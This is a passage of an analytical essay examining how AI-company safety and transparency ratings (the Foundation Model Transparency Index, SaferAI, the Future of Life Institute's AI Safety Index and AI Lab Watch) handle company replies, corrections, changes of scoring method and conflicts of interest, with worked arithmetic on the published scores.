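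In 2025 the team sent a scored draft to all 13 companies, including the six that had not written reports. The companies had only one week to send a first response, but many then had long email exchanges or meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points.

| Edition | What companies saw | Time to reply | Evidence they could use | Outcome |
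|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 100 draft scores, with sources and justifications | Two weeks | Information public by September 15, 2023 | Average gain of 1.25 points for the eight companies that contested scores |
| May 2024 | Their own report, with draft scores | Several weeks | New disclosures as well | Final reports also show disclosures that earned no point |
| December 2025 | A report with draft scores and justifications | One week for a first response, then further discussion | New disclosures as well | Average gain of 9.71 points |

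Companies gained about one point for every seven scores they contested in 2023, and about one for every two disclosures they updated in 2025. The rate more likely rose because a company could now earn a point by publishing something it had previously kept private than because the team made more mistakes. The team's two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the scores in 2025, the highest agreement of any edition.

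The 2025 gains therefore mix corrections with new disclosures, and the average doesn't separate them. This matters less for a transparency index than for other ratings, because a company that publishes its energy use becomes more transparent by doing so. In a safety rating, the same disclosure might raise the company's score without any change in how it manages risk.

The average also has an oddity that bears on who gained. It can't cover all 13 companies if every score is a whole number:

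```
126 / 13 = 9.69
127 / 13 = 9.77
 68 /  7 = 9.71
```

Seven companies wrote their own reports that year, so 9.71 is probably their average gain. If so, those seven together gained 68 of the Index's 529 total points after seeing their drafts. The other six may have gained points too, but the average wouldn't include them.

AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished with 66, so its draft score must have been 47. The best company in the group below it finished with 46, so nearly all of AI21 Labs' lead over that group appeared during the reply stage. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that prepare their own reports and engage more with the team score considerably higher, and that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in.

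Companies have a right of reply, but in every edition the researchers who gave a score also decided whether to accept objections to it, with no outside referee. The researchers publish their reasons and have a reputation to protect, which is some safeguard. A company that still disagrees can say so publicly, and in 2023 the team invited all ten companies to publish a response.

### Three figures for one ceiling

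SaferAI relies on its own researchers to find errors. For the study by Stelling and colleagues, they kept revising the scores after an internal review until few disagreements remained. The study's description of the scoring process doesn't include a step where companies see a draft. Companies and readers can check the reasons for each score once they are published.

The study's peer ceiling needs such a check because it is 54% in the abstract, 52% in one version of the full text, and 51% in another. Neither the abstract nor the summary of results with the 52% figure explains the difference.

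The component scores explain most of it. The ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation, one of the four dimensions, is 30% in one text and 28% in the other. The ceiling for risk identification is 47% in both. If the other two ceilings also stayed the same, the overall figures follow:

```
(47 + 30 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 51.5, or 52%
(47 + 28 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 51.0, or 51%
```

The researchers evidently changed some scores in that dimension. In the text with the higher ceiling, Meta leads with 30% and OpenAI has 25%. In the other text, OpenAI leads with 28% and Meta has 27%. Meta's overall score differs accordingly, at 22% in one and 21% in the other.

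The 54% doesn't match either set of scores. To produce it, the four ceilings would have to add up to roughly ten points more. It may be a copying error, since 54% is also the ceiling for risk treatment alone, or it may come from another round of scoring. The abstract describes the ceiling as triple the median of 18%, which is exactly right for 54% and roughly right for the ceilings from the two sets of scores.

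The text that gives the 52% ceiling has at least one other inconsistency. Stelling and colleagues write there that Microsoft and NVIDIA both score 18% overall, but the table lists only one company at 18%.

None of this weakens the study's main finding, because even 54% is a poor result for the best practices of twelve companies combined. It matters more for tracking how each company's framework improves, which is why the researchers want to keep the method fixed. Someone who compared the two texts could mistake Meta's three-point difference in risk analysis for a change in Meta's framework, when the scorers may only have changed their minds. A sentence listing the revised scores would prevent this.

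### The Index of December 13

The dates of the AI Safety Index's Winter 2025 edition are similarly unclear. Cumming announced the edition on December 2, 2025, but the full report's file name is dated December 13, and the Future of Life Institute lists December 13 as both the publication date and the latest update of the edition's two-page summary. The report's cover is dated only "December 2025", so two people with different copies might not notice the difference.

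An earlier copy of the summary, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), has the same eight overall scores and grades as the later report, and the same 48 domain grades. The earlier copy's file name includes the date December 1.

The Future of Life Institute therefore seems to have put new files online eleven days after the release without changing any result. It might have fixed a typo or a broken link, or just uploaded the same document again. If the staff did revise the text, they missed a repetition in the December 13 report, where two items in the same list recommend that DeepSeek publish a whistleblower policy.

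The Summer 2026 report contains a similar error. It refers to "eight companies", but the Future of Life Institute's scorecard has nine. The previous edition covered eight, so the staff probably reused a sentence without updating the number. The error doesn't affect any grade.

A factual error in the evidence would be harder to fix in the AI Safety Index than in the Transparency Index. In the Transparency Index, a correction changes one indicator and moves the total by a point. In the AI Safety Index, staff would have to send the corrected evidence back to the reviewers and ask whether it changes their domain grades, and the reviewers might disagree about whether to raise a grade.

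A correction could noticeably change the results. If it led every reviewer to raise a company's score in one domain by one step of 0.3, the company's overall score would rise by 0.05, five times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in July 2026.

Finding such errors before publication is also better because the first results spread quickly. Axios reported on July 7 that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Many people who read those ranks would never hear of a later correction on the Institute's website.

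### What a correction record should contain

A useful record of a change includes its date, the old and new scores, the reason, and the source of the information. The date lets anyone who has cited a score tell which version they used. The two scores show how much the error mattered. The reason shows whether the watchdog made a mistake or the company disclosed something new, and the source helps readers judge how far to trust the new information.

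The cases above have only some of these:

| Case | Date | Old and new result | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, Anthropic | Date of the forum comment | 45, then 48 | Feedback from the company, not matched to individual points | Named employee |
| Transparency Index, AI21 Labs | August to September 2025 | 47 (by subtraction), then 66 | Reply stage in general | The company |
| SaferAI, peer ceiling | None | 51%, 52% and 54% in different places | None | None |
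| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | December 13, 2025 | No change in grades | None | None |

None of the four main projects seems to keep a public log with all five items. Stein-Perlman's comment about Anthropic comes closest for a single correction, lacking only a breakdown of the three points. But he posted it on a forum, so someone looking up Anthropic's score on AI Lab Watch might never see it.

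The Transparency Index has the best system overall. The team publishes a justification for each score and keeps the companies' reports in a public code repository, which stores earlier versions of each file and the date of each change. If the team corrects a report after publication, anyone can compare the two versions. If the team also published the drafts that companies dispute before publication next to the final scores, readers could see which 19 points AI21 Labs gained and whether the team had overlooked evidence or the company had disclosed something new.

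A log would also help readers check for the bias toward companies that answer. They could count each company's corrections and see how many lowered a score. The gains the Transparency Index team reports are net figures, so some scores may have fallen during the reply stage, but the averages don't show how many. If a log had dozens of increases and almost no decreases, the watchdog would have good reason to look for errors in the companies' favor.

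## Changing the scoring method between editions

A watchdog may change a score to correct a mistake or because it has rewritten its scoring rules. After a rule change, old and new scores may not measure the same thing. A change of method that makes them not directly comparable is called a break in the series.

Keeping the same scoring method lets readers see whether a company has improved, but the questions can become outdated. When the Transparency Index team wrote its first 100 indicators in 2023, it didn't ask about synthetic data (training data that AI models produce) or the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. By 2025 it thought both important enough to add. Questions also become less useful as companies learn to answer them. In 2024, for 96 of the 100 indicators, at least one company earned the point, and Bommasani et al. were already considering stricter thresholds and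 new indicators. Wan and colleagues later complained that companies had earned points under the old rules for useless disclosures, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation."

The Human Development Index, an older index that compares countries on health, education and income, changed its method several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because academics had criticized it. Bommasani and colleagues note that the changes make its editions harder to compare, but that it remains one of the most trusted and popular indices of its kind.

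### Splitting a change in two

When the evidence and the method both change, the change in a company's score has two parts:

```
Change in score = effect of new evidence under the new method
                + effect of the new method on old evidence
```

In a hypothetical example, a watchdog asks ten yes-or-no questions, and a company gets 7 points. The next year the watchdog replaces several questions with harder ones, and the company gets 5. To find out why, the watchdog regrades the first year's documents with the new questions, and they earn 4 points.

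```
New evidence, new method:   5 - 4 = +1
New method, old evidence:   4 - 7 = -3
Change in score:            5 - 7 = -2
```

The company disclosed slightly more than before, although its published score fell by two points.

The split requires that third grade, the 4, which takes extra work. That grade can also mislead, because the company wrote its old documents to answer the old questions. If nobody asked about water use last year, the documents may not mention it, even if the company would have supplied the figure. The old evidence then scores lower than it should, which exaggerates the company's improvement. The safest comparison uses only questions that both methods share.

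A watchdog could also split the change in score the other way, by grading the new documents with the old questions. If they earned 7 points, the company would seem not to have changed, and the new method would account for the whole drop. Both answers are right, because the company improved on what the new questions cover and stayed the same on the old ones.

### The Transparency Index's rise and fall

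The Transparency Index series started earliest and has one average for each of its three editions. The column for the same six companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) is calculated from their published scores and score changes.

| Edition | Average, all companies | Average, same six companies | Companies | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
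| October 2023 | 37 | 35.8 | 10 | Original 100 | The Index team |
| May 2024 | 58 | 53.8 | 14 | Same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 40.69 | 43.0 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

The indicators can't explain the rise of 21 points in 2024, because the team kept both the questions and the standard for each point. The choice of companies explains little of it, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. (One of the eight is a loose match. For Hugging Face, the team replaced BLOOM-Z with a model that the company had built with ServiceNow and a different collaboration, BigCode.)

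The main change was who supplied the evidence. For three companies, the team graded the same model twice. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. Since the models were the same, those gains must have come from new disclosures by the companies or from evidence the team had missed the first time.

Bommasani et al. calculated that information that companies made public during the 2024 process added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, or 7 points higher than in 2023. It is hard to say whether the method or the companies should get credit for the 14.2 points. The companies did become more transparent, but mostly because the new method asked them to write everything down.

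### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 57.93 to 40.69 in December 2025. Stanford HAI announced the result under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline" and mentioned the new criteria further down. Because the list of companies, most of the indicators and the source of some of the evidence had also changed, the lower average does not by itself show that companies became less transparent.

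The effect of the list of companies is the easiest to work out. Nine companies were in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | -2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | -5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | -6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | -9 | Company |
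| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | -14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | -29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | -37 | Index team |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | -6.1 | |

These nine fell by 6.1 points on average, about a third of the headline figure. The rest comes from companies leaving and joining:

```
Five companies left:       57.93 -> 55.33    -2.60
Nine companies stayed:     55.33 -> 49.22    -6.11
Four companies joined:     49.22 -> 40.69    -8.53
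Total                                       -17.24
```

The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points and account for half of the fall. Their scores are evidence about the state of the industry in 2025 but not of a decline, since nobody had graded them in 2024.

The 2024 average covered only volunteers, because the team asked 19 developers for reports and graded the 14 that agreed. xAI was one of the five that didn't take part. In 2025 the team graded xAI anyway, and it tied for last. The seven companies that volunteered in 2025 averaged 54, only about 4 points below the 2024 average.

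The source of the evidence matters even among the nine companies that stayed. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write those for Anthropic and Mistral. The other seven companies' scores fell by only 1.9 points on average, but individual changes ranged from IBM's gain of 31 points to Meta's loss of 29, with a median loss of 6.

Mistral's 37-point loss is therefore ambiguous. The company lost every point it had on the resources behind its model, and companies often have information about these resources that outsiders can't find. On 59% of the indicators in that domain, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

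Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing scores on six indicators where the evidence has to be public anyway, such as whether a company has released its model's weights or publishes its terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and those that didn't averaged 3.5. The gap is about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole Index. Six indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but the companies that didn't write reports do seem to be less transparent, and the procedure probably lowers their scores somewhat as well.

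### What the new indicators did

Scores on models' capabilities show how much new questions can matter. In 2024 companies earned 89% of the available points on this topic. In 2025 they earned 40%, even though 12 of the 13 companies had published capability tests. The team had written four indicators for the topic, including two that almost nobody satisfied:

| Capability indicator in 2025 | Companies that earned the point, out of 13 |
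|---|---|
| Publishes test results when it releases the model | 12 |
| Lists the capabilities it specifically trained for | 7 |
| Releases the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | 2 |
| Measures how far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

The companies would have earned 73% on the first two indicators alone. The two stricter indicators are good, since a model can score well on a test just because its training data included the answers. But companies had rarely disclosed the information these indicators require before, so a low score doesn't mean they had become more secretive about capabilities.

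Some changes made points easier to get. The team now asked about the five largest sources of training data instead of all of them. A company that lacked some information could also earn the point by saying so and naming who had it. For example, a developer that rented its computers could earn the point for energy use by explaining that only the cloud provider knew the figure.

This rule may have helped IBM and Writer, the two companies whose scores rose. Both told the team that they lacked information from their business customers about how people use their models. Writer earned all the points on usage data and IBM earned 80%, against an average of 25%. It is unclear how many of those points came from the rule, but the rule probably helped companies that sell to businesses more than companies with their own chatbots, since the latter can see how people use their models.

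The team also changed the instructions from 2024 by giving companies, for the first time, an example of a good answer for each indicator. IBM copied the format of the examples almost throughout. The shared format makes the reports easier to compare, but the examples may also have raised the scores of companies that followed the instructions carefully.

Wan and colleagues did not grade the 2024 reports with the 2025 indicators, so nobody can calculate the two parts of the change exactly. They also don't give an average for the nine unchanged indicators, which would be the cleanest comparison available. What they do provide is a set of individual cases in which a company disclosed less than before:

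| Company | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) | Nothing on the amount of data |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | Nothing on the supplier |
| Meta | It trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and the hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | An open model, Mistral 7B | A closed model, Mistral Medium 3 |

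These cases are much better evidence of a decline than the average is, because a change in scoring can't explain why OpenAI stopped naming its supplier. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published one for Llama 2. Still, the team picked these cases to illustrate regress, so they can't show how common it was.

Another sign of decline doesn't depend on the indicators. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. The team had contacted a somewhat different set of companies, but two of the nine that it graded both times, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own. (Anthropic still discussed its draft with the team at length, so its overall effort may not have fallen.)

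A fair summary is that some large developers, especially Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, became less open between 2024 and 2025, while IBM and Writer probably became more open. At most about 6 points of the 17-point drop in the average can reflect changes at companies the team graded both times, and the new indicators explain an unknown share of those 6. The whole industry may have become less transparent, as claimed, but the two averages are weak evidence for it.

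Comparing 2025 with 2023 is even riskier, because in 2023 the team searched for all the evidence itself and used the old questions. Stanford CRFM notes that the 2025 average is 4 points higher than the 2023 average, and Wan and colleagues describe transparency as back at its 2023 level, but the two averages could be close by coincidence. The ranking of the six companies that appear in every edition is somewhat more informative, since in any given year all six faced the same questions. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last of the six, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

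### SaferAI reads less

Between October 2024 and July 2025, SaferAI changed the evidence it used as well as its scale and criteria. Its researchers considered public documents of all kinds in the first round but only the safety frameworks in the second.

Semafor's report that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in 2024 on the companies' earlier frameworks can't be quite right. Meta didn't publish a framework until February 2025, yet Semafor also reported that Meta scored half as much as Google DeepMind in the 2024 round, so SaferAI must have given Meta credit for something else.

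The narrower scope removed the advantage of companies that publish a lot, and by 2025 it also made practical sense. Campos told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans", so there would have been few frameworks to compare. Stelling and colleagues add that new laws increasingly refer to these frameworks, which makes it more important to know what they commit a company to.

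Anthropic and Google DeepMind both received lower scores in July 2025 than in October 2024. Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, in the first round and 35% in the second. The two scores are based on different criteria and different documents, so the nine-point difference does not measure a decline in its risk management.

The new scope particularly hurt Google DeepMind, whose safety research no longer counted, and Meta overtook it. Part of Meta's gain was real, since it had written a framework in the meantime, but it also benefited from a method that scored only frameworks. The size of each effect cannot be known without regrading the 2024 documents.

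Stelling and colleagues have since made a cleaner comparison, using the same criteria to examine how a company's revisions to its framework affect its scores. Some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. The researchers argue that companies should publish change logs with their reasons, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Watchdogs could follow the same advice when they revise a rubric.

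### The AI Safety Index changes a little at a time

The Future of Life Institute's four editions have had 42, 33, 35 and 37 indicators. The largest revision came between the first and second editions, when the Institute cut the total by nine.

The second edition also took its grades for safety frameworks from a new source. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, they came from a report that SaferAI released the same day, so SaferAI's new method became part of the Index's method. In later editions, the Institute's own panel has graded safety frameworks.

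The Institute attributed OpenAI's rise past Google DeepMind in that edition partly to OpenAI's greater openness, since it had published its whistleblowing policy and answered the survey. Besides these changes in behavior, the new source of grades may also have contributed, because SaferAI had just rated OpenAI's framework well above Google DeepMind's.

The next change in scores was largest for the two Chinese companies. These are the overall scores of the seven companies in each of the last three editions:

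| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

DeepSeek's score on the Future of Life Institute scorecard almost tripled in five months, then lost most of that gain. The company's practices could have improved and worsened that fast, but a change in the grading seems more likely. The December scorecard included a section on Chinese regulation, which the Institute uses to offset its method's Western bias. If reviewers gave companies more credit for obeying Chinese rules, Z.ai and DeepSeek would both have gained without doing anything differently, though this doesn't explain why DeepSeek's score then fell so far.

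The 2026 edition added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and military use. Both appear to be in the current harms domain, which grew from seven indicators to nine while the other five domains stayed the same size. They were reasonable additions given what AI companies had been doing, though one of the 2026 reviewers still found the domain's indicators unrepresentative of current harms.

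Because the six domains always count equally, adding indicators to one domain couldn't change the weight of anything in the others. If a reviewer weighted that domain's indicators evenly, each of the seven older ones would have dropped from about 2.4% of the total score to 1.9%.

This makes it possible to check whether the new indicators caused the lower scores in 2026. The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The next table shows the averages of their domain grades, converted from the published letters to numbers. These figures are approximate because the Institute seems to round its letter grades down.

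| Domain | Indicators, December 2025 | Indicators, July 2026 | Average grade, December 2025 | Average grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| Current harms | 7 | 9 | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 10 | 2.01 | 1.71 |

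The score for the domain with the new indicators rose slightly. Scores fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, where the indicators hadn't changed, so the new indicators almost certainly didn't cause the overall decline.

Experts set the grades by judgment, so their standard can change even when the indicators stay the same, and a lower grade doesn't prove that a company got worse. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all dropped to an F in risk assessment at the same time, from a D+ and two Ds. All three could have neglected risk assessment at once, but stricter reviewers would produce the same result. A reviewer might reasonably expect more testing from a company whose models have become more dangerous, and then its grade would fall even if it tested as much as before.

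Changes in the list of companies also affected this average. Across all companies in each edition, it fell from 1.56 to 1.27. More than half of that drop came from a lower average score among the eight companies already in the Index, and the rest came from adding Mistral, which finished last.

The Institute also has reason to keep its changes small because a company that lost a grade because of rewritten indicators could accuse it of "moving the goalposts." Axios reported that the 2026 panel made that accusation against the leading companies when they weakened their pledges to pause development.

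### AI Lab Watch starts again

Stein-Perlman made the most complete change, replacing the whole scorecard when he relaunched AI Lab Watch in May 2025. The 2024 version had categories for deployment and internal governance, which are not among the seven categories in the July 2025 version.

Anthropic's score was 48 after corrections in 2024 and 27% in July 2025. The two scores are almost no evidence of whether Anthropic had changed, because they were based on different criteria. Stein-Perlman chose the new criteria to reflect what he thought mattered most and did not try to keep scores comparable between editions.

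This was probably the right decision for his site, which had no regular editions for readers to compare. He regarded the scorecard mainly as a collection of information, and better criteria would improve that collection even if they made the old totals useless. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic improved between the two versions has to ignore the totals and compare what Stein-Perlman recorded about particular practices, such as the company's testing for dangerous capabilities.

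## Independence, conflicts of interest and openness

Readers can't inspect an AI company themselves, so a grade is only useful if they have reason to trust it. They might trust it because the graders gain nothing from a particular result, or at least disclose what they stand to gain. They might also trust it because they can retrace how the graders reached it.

### SaferAI and the framework it helped write

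SaferAI has the most direct conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and then scored that framework alongside eleven others. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes, one to the list of companies and one to the results.

Both footnotes are the same short sentence. Readers learn that SaferAI contributed, but not how much, whether G42 paid for the help, or whether the people who advised G42 also scored it.

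The scorers might have been too generous to a text their colleagues had worked on. Before rounding, G42 has 24.25% and Meta has 21.25%, so G42 would have needed about three undeserved points to take third place from Meta. Under the July 2025 weights, moving up one level on one of the heavier criteria was worth 1.25 points, so one lenient judgment couldn't have put G42 ahead. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so anyone who suspects several lenient judgments can check.

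G42 may also have known what the graders wanted. SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a 2025 paper whose lead author is SaferAI's founder, Campos. An adviser from SaferAI would presumably recommend the practices SaferAI believes in, and a company that adopted them would score well without any favoritism. G42's score would then be correct, but it would partly measure how closely the company had followed the graders' advice.

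G42's results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. It scored 38% in risk governance, second only to Anthropic, and did much less well elsewhere. Without governance, it would have come fifth:

```
G42:              (17 + 18 + 24) / 3 = 19.7
Meta:             (23 + 27 + 20) / 3 = 23.3
Google DeepMind:  (22 + 21 + 27) / 3 = 23.3
```

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risks may not exist yet. An outside adviser could therefore help most with governance, but that is also what a company could most easily improve on its own.

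SaferAI could have avoided the problem by leaving G42 out of the ranking or asking someone else to score it. Leaving it out would have changed the results little, since the median score of the other eleven companies is also 18%.

### A campaigner that gives grades

The Future of Life Institute has a stake in what people conclude from its grades because it campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help make the case for it. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state safety rules in the United States. In Cumming's announcement of the December 2025 results, Tegmark complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and kept lobbying against binding standards.

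This interest gives the Institute a reason to want low grades for the whole industry, but no obvious reason to favor one company over another. Readers therefore have more reason to doubt the level of the grades than the ranking.

Some indicators do bring the Institute's opinions into the comparison of companies. One covers how a company engages with proposed AI safety laws, and another whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Both plausibly matter for safety. But a reviewer who shared the Institute's views might mark a company down for disagreeing, even if it opposed a bill because the bill was badly written, or played down catastrophic risks because its leaders sincerely doubted them.

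The 2026 report has a fairer test of the same behavior. In it, the Future of Life Institute tells OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their own safety commitments. This test doesn't depend on the grader being right about regulation.

The Institute's founders also have ties to companies in the Index. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). He also led Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021. Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety as a Google DeepMind research scientist. If these ties had any effect, they would favor the companies that ranked first and third in July 2026. But the outside panel gives the grades, so a founder could influence them only indirectly, for example through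 the choice of indicators.

### Credit for signing the Institute's own statement

The clearest overlap between the Institute's campaigning and its grading is the indicator for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Institute as the organizer. The Institute's own press release, by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also credits the Institute with launching it. (The release now carries a date in March 2026, but the Future of Life Institute newsletter gives the launch date as October 22, 2025.)

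The Institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint where AI is most capable, and puts safety ahead of competition. It considers a signature from the company's leadership especially valuable. In 2026 it found one only at Z.ai, whose chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed. It also found signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none from the other five companies.

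In the grading sheets, the Institute defines the Statement as an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition, without mentioning that the Institute organized it. Cumming's announcement reports that Peng Zhang signed the Statement but also omits the Institute's role. SaferAI's disclosure about G42 was too brief, but it at least appeared next to the results.

People who take AI risk seriously also disagree about the Statement. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, a blog post that defends it, recounts the objections of Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Ball thought that enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require a global body with dangerous powers. He was particularly worried about the condition that superintelligence must first be proven safe, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a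 ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are much easier to implement.

Tegmark's reply is a good defense of signing a statement without a detailed plan, but it doesn't show that companies which decline to sign are less safe or open. An indicator that credited companies for publishing a clear position on superintelligence, whether or not it matched the Institute's, would fit better in a domain about information sharing.

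The Institute has a stronger case for its indicator on whether companies answer its survey. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so the survey is one of the few ways to learn about the other companies' policies. But a company that answers already benefits on other indicators, because reviewers see what it disclosed. The separate indicator gives it credit again for cooperating with the Institute.

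Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba Cloud gives a rough idea of how much the two indicators matter. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the Statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Both got a D for information sharing, so the difference wasn't enough to earn Z.ai a higher letter grade.

It may still have affected the ranking, in which Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai had the lower grade in governance and the same letters in the other five domains, so it must have made up the difference in fractions that the letters hide. If five reviewers graded information sharing and one of them gave Z.ai a single extra grade step, that alone would add 0.01 to its overall score:

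```
0.3 / 5 reviewers = 0.06 in the domain
0.06 / 6 domains  = 0.01 overall
```

Readers can't find out whether this happened, because they can't see the individual grades.

### What the panelists have signed

The Institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and their "absence of conflicts of interest." Six of the seven in 2026 hold university posts. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led organization that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute doesn't define a conflict in its account of the selection, but it seems to mean ties to the companies, since several reviewers have publicly sided with the Institute on policy.

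At least one reviewer, Stuart Russell, signed the Superintelligence Statement. Hardin quotes him defending it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Another reviewer, Yi Zeng, signed the Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence. David Krueger founded Evitable, which supports an indefinite international moratorium on AI development. Encode, then called Encode Justice, wrote an open letter with the Institute.

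Krueger, Zeng and a fourth reviewer, Sharon Li, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too, so a signature is little evidence that a reviewer opposes the industry.

Russell was therefore on a panel that judged companies partly on whether they had endorsed a text he had endorsed himself. He may not have graded that domain, but the Institute doesn't publish which panelists graded which domains.

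A declaration of interests under each reviewer's biography would be better than excluding everyone with a public position, because exclusion would rule out many of the people who know the subject best. The declaration could list funding, ties to AI companies, and relevant statements the reviewer has signed. The Institute already asks companies for similar information about their outside testers.

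### Published reasons and confidential grades

SaferAI is much more open about its scoring than the Institute is. For each of its 780 judgments, SaferAI publishes the score, a quotation from the company's framework, the reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words. The Institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw and some of their comments anonymously, but only the average of their grades.

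| Project | Smallest published score | Published reasons | Who scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | One criterion | A quotation and an explanation for each score | SaferAI researchers |
| Transparency Index | One indicator | A justification for each score | The Index team |
| AI Lab Watch | One criterion | The criteria and public evidence behind the scores | Stein-Perlman |
| AI Safety Index | One domain | Evidence for each indicator, with selected comments from reviewers | A named panel, with individual grades confidential |

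For example, a reader who doubts Meta's 41% score for risk modeling can look up the passage SaferAI credited, in which Meta describes how an AI might break into a well-protected corporate network without human help. The reader might think the passage deserves 25% or 50%, but can see what the disagreement is about.

Readers can see the evidence behind Meta's D+ in governance and learn that reviewers objected to Meta enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. But they can't tell how much the enforcement lowered the grade, or whether some reviewers ignored it.

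Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid. A professor whose students want jobs at Anthropic, or whose research depends on access to OpenAI's models, might hesitate to give either company a public F. The anonymous comments in the 2026 report are frank. One reviewer called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow," and another described Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk as "sensible but entirely inadequate."

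However, some reviewers are just as frank under their own names. In Cumming's announcement, Russell wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He said they instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three. Tegan Maharaj, another reviewer, said in the same announcement that a description of today's chatbots would have sounded like "a paranoid fever dream" in 2016. Confidentiality probably matters more for less outspoken reviewers, and for comparisons between companies, which can cause more trouble than criticism of a whole industry.

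The Institute could keep the reviewers' names secret but publish their individual grades for each company and domain, shuffling the order each time so that nobody could easily follow one reviewer through the table. Readers would then see whether Anthropic's B in governance reflected general agreement or a mix of As and Cs. People who know the panel might still guess who gave an unusual grade, especially if only two or three reviewers covered the domain, but showing how much the experts disagree seems worth that risk.

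SaferAI's openness also has a limit, because very few readers will work through 100,000 words. The companies will therefore probably do most of the checking, and they have little reason to report a score that is too high.

### Trusting one person

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, he said it had no funding and no affiliation with any organization. That ruled out the most obvious conflicts, but it meant that no institution vouched for the site. One reader who supported the project complained that the site gave no personal information or credentials, and no good reason to trust it.

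Stein-Perlman later put his name and his main worry on the site, which answered part of the complaint. An author's credentials matter more when the author has to rely on judgment, as Stein-Perlman did for the weights, than when readers can check a score against listed criteria and public sources.

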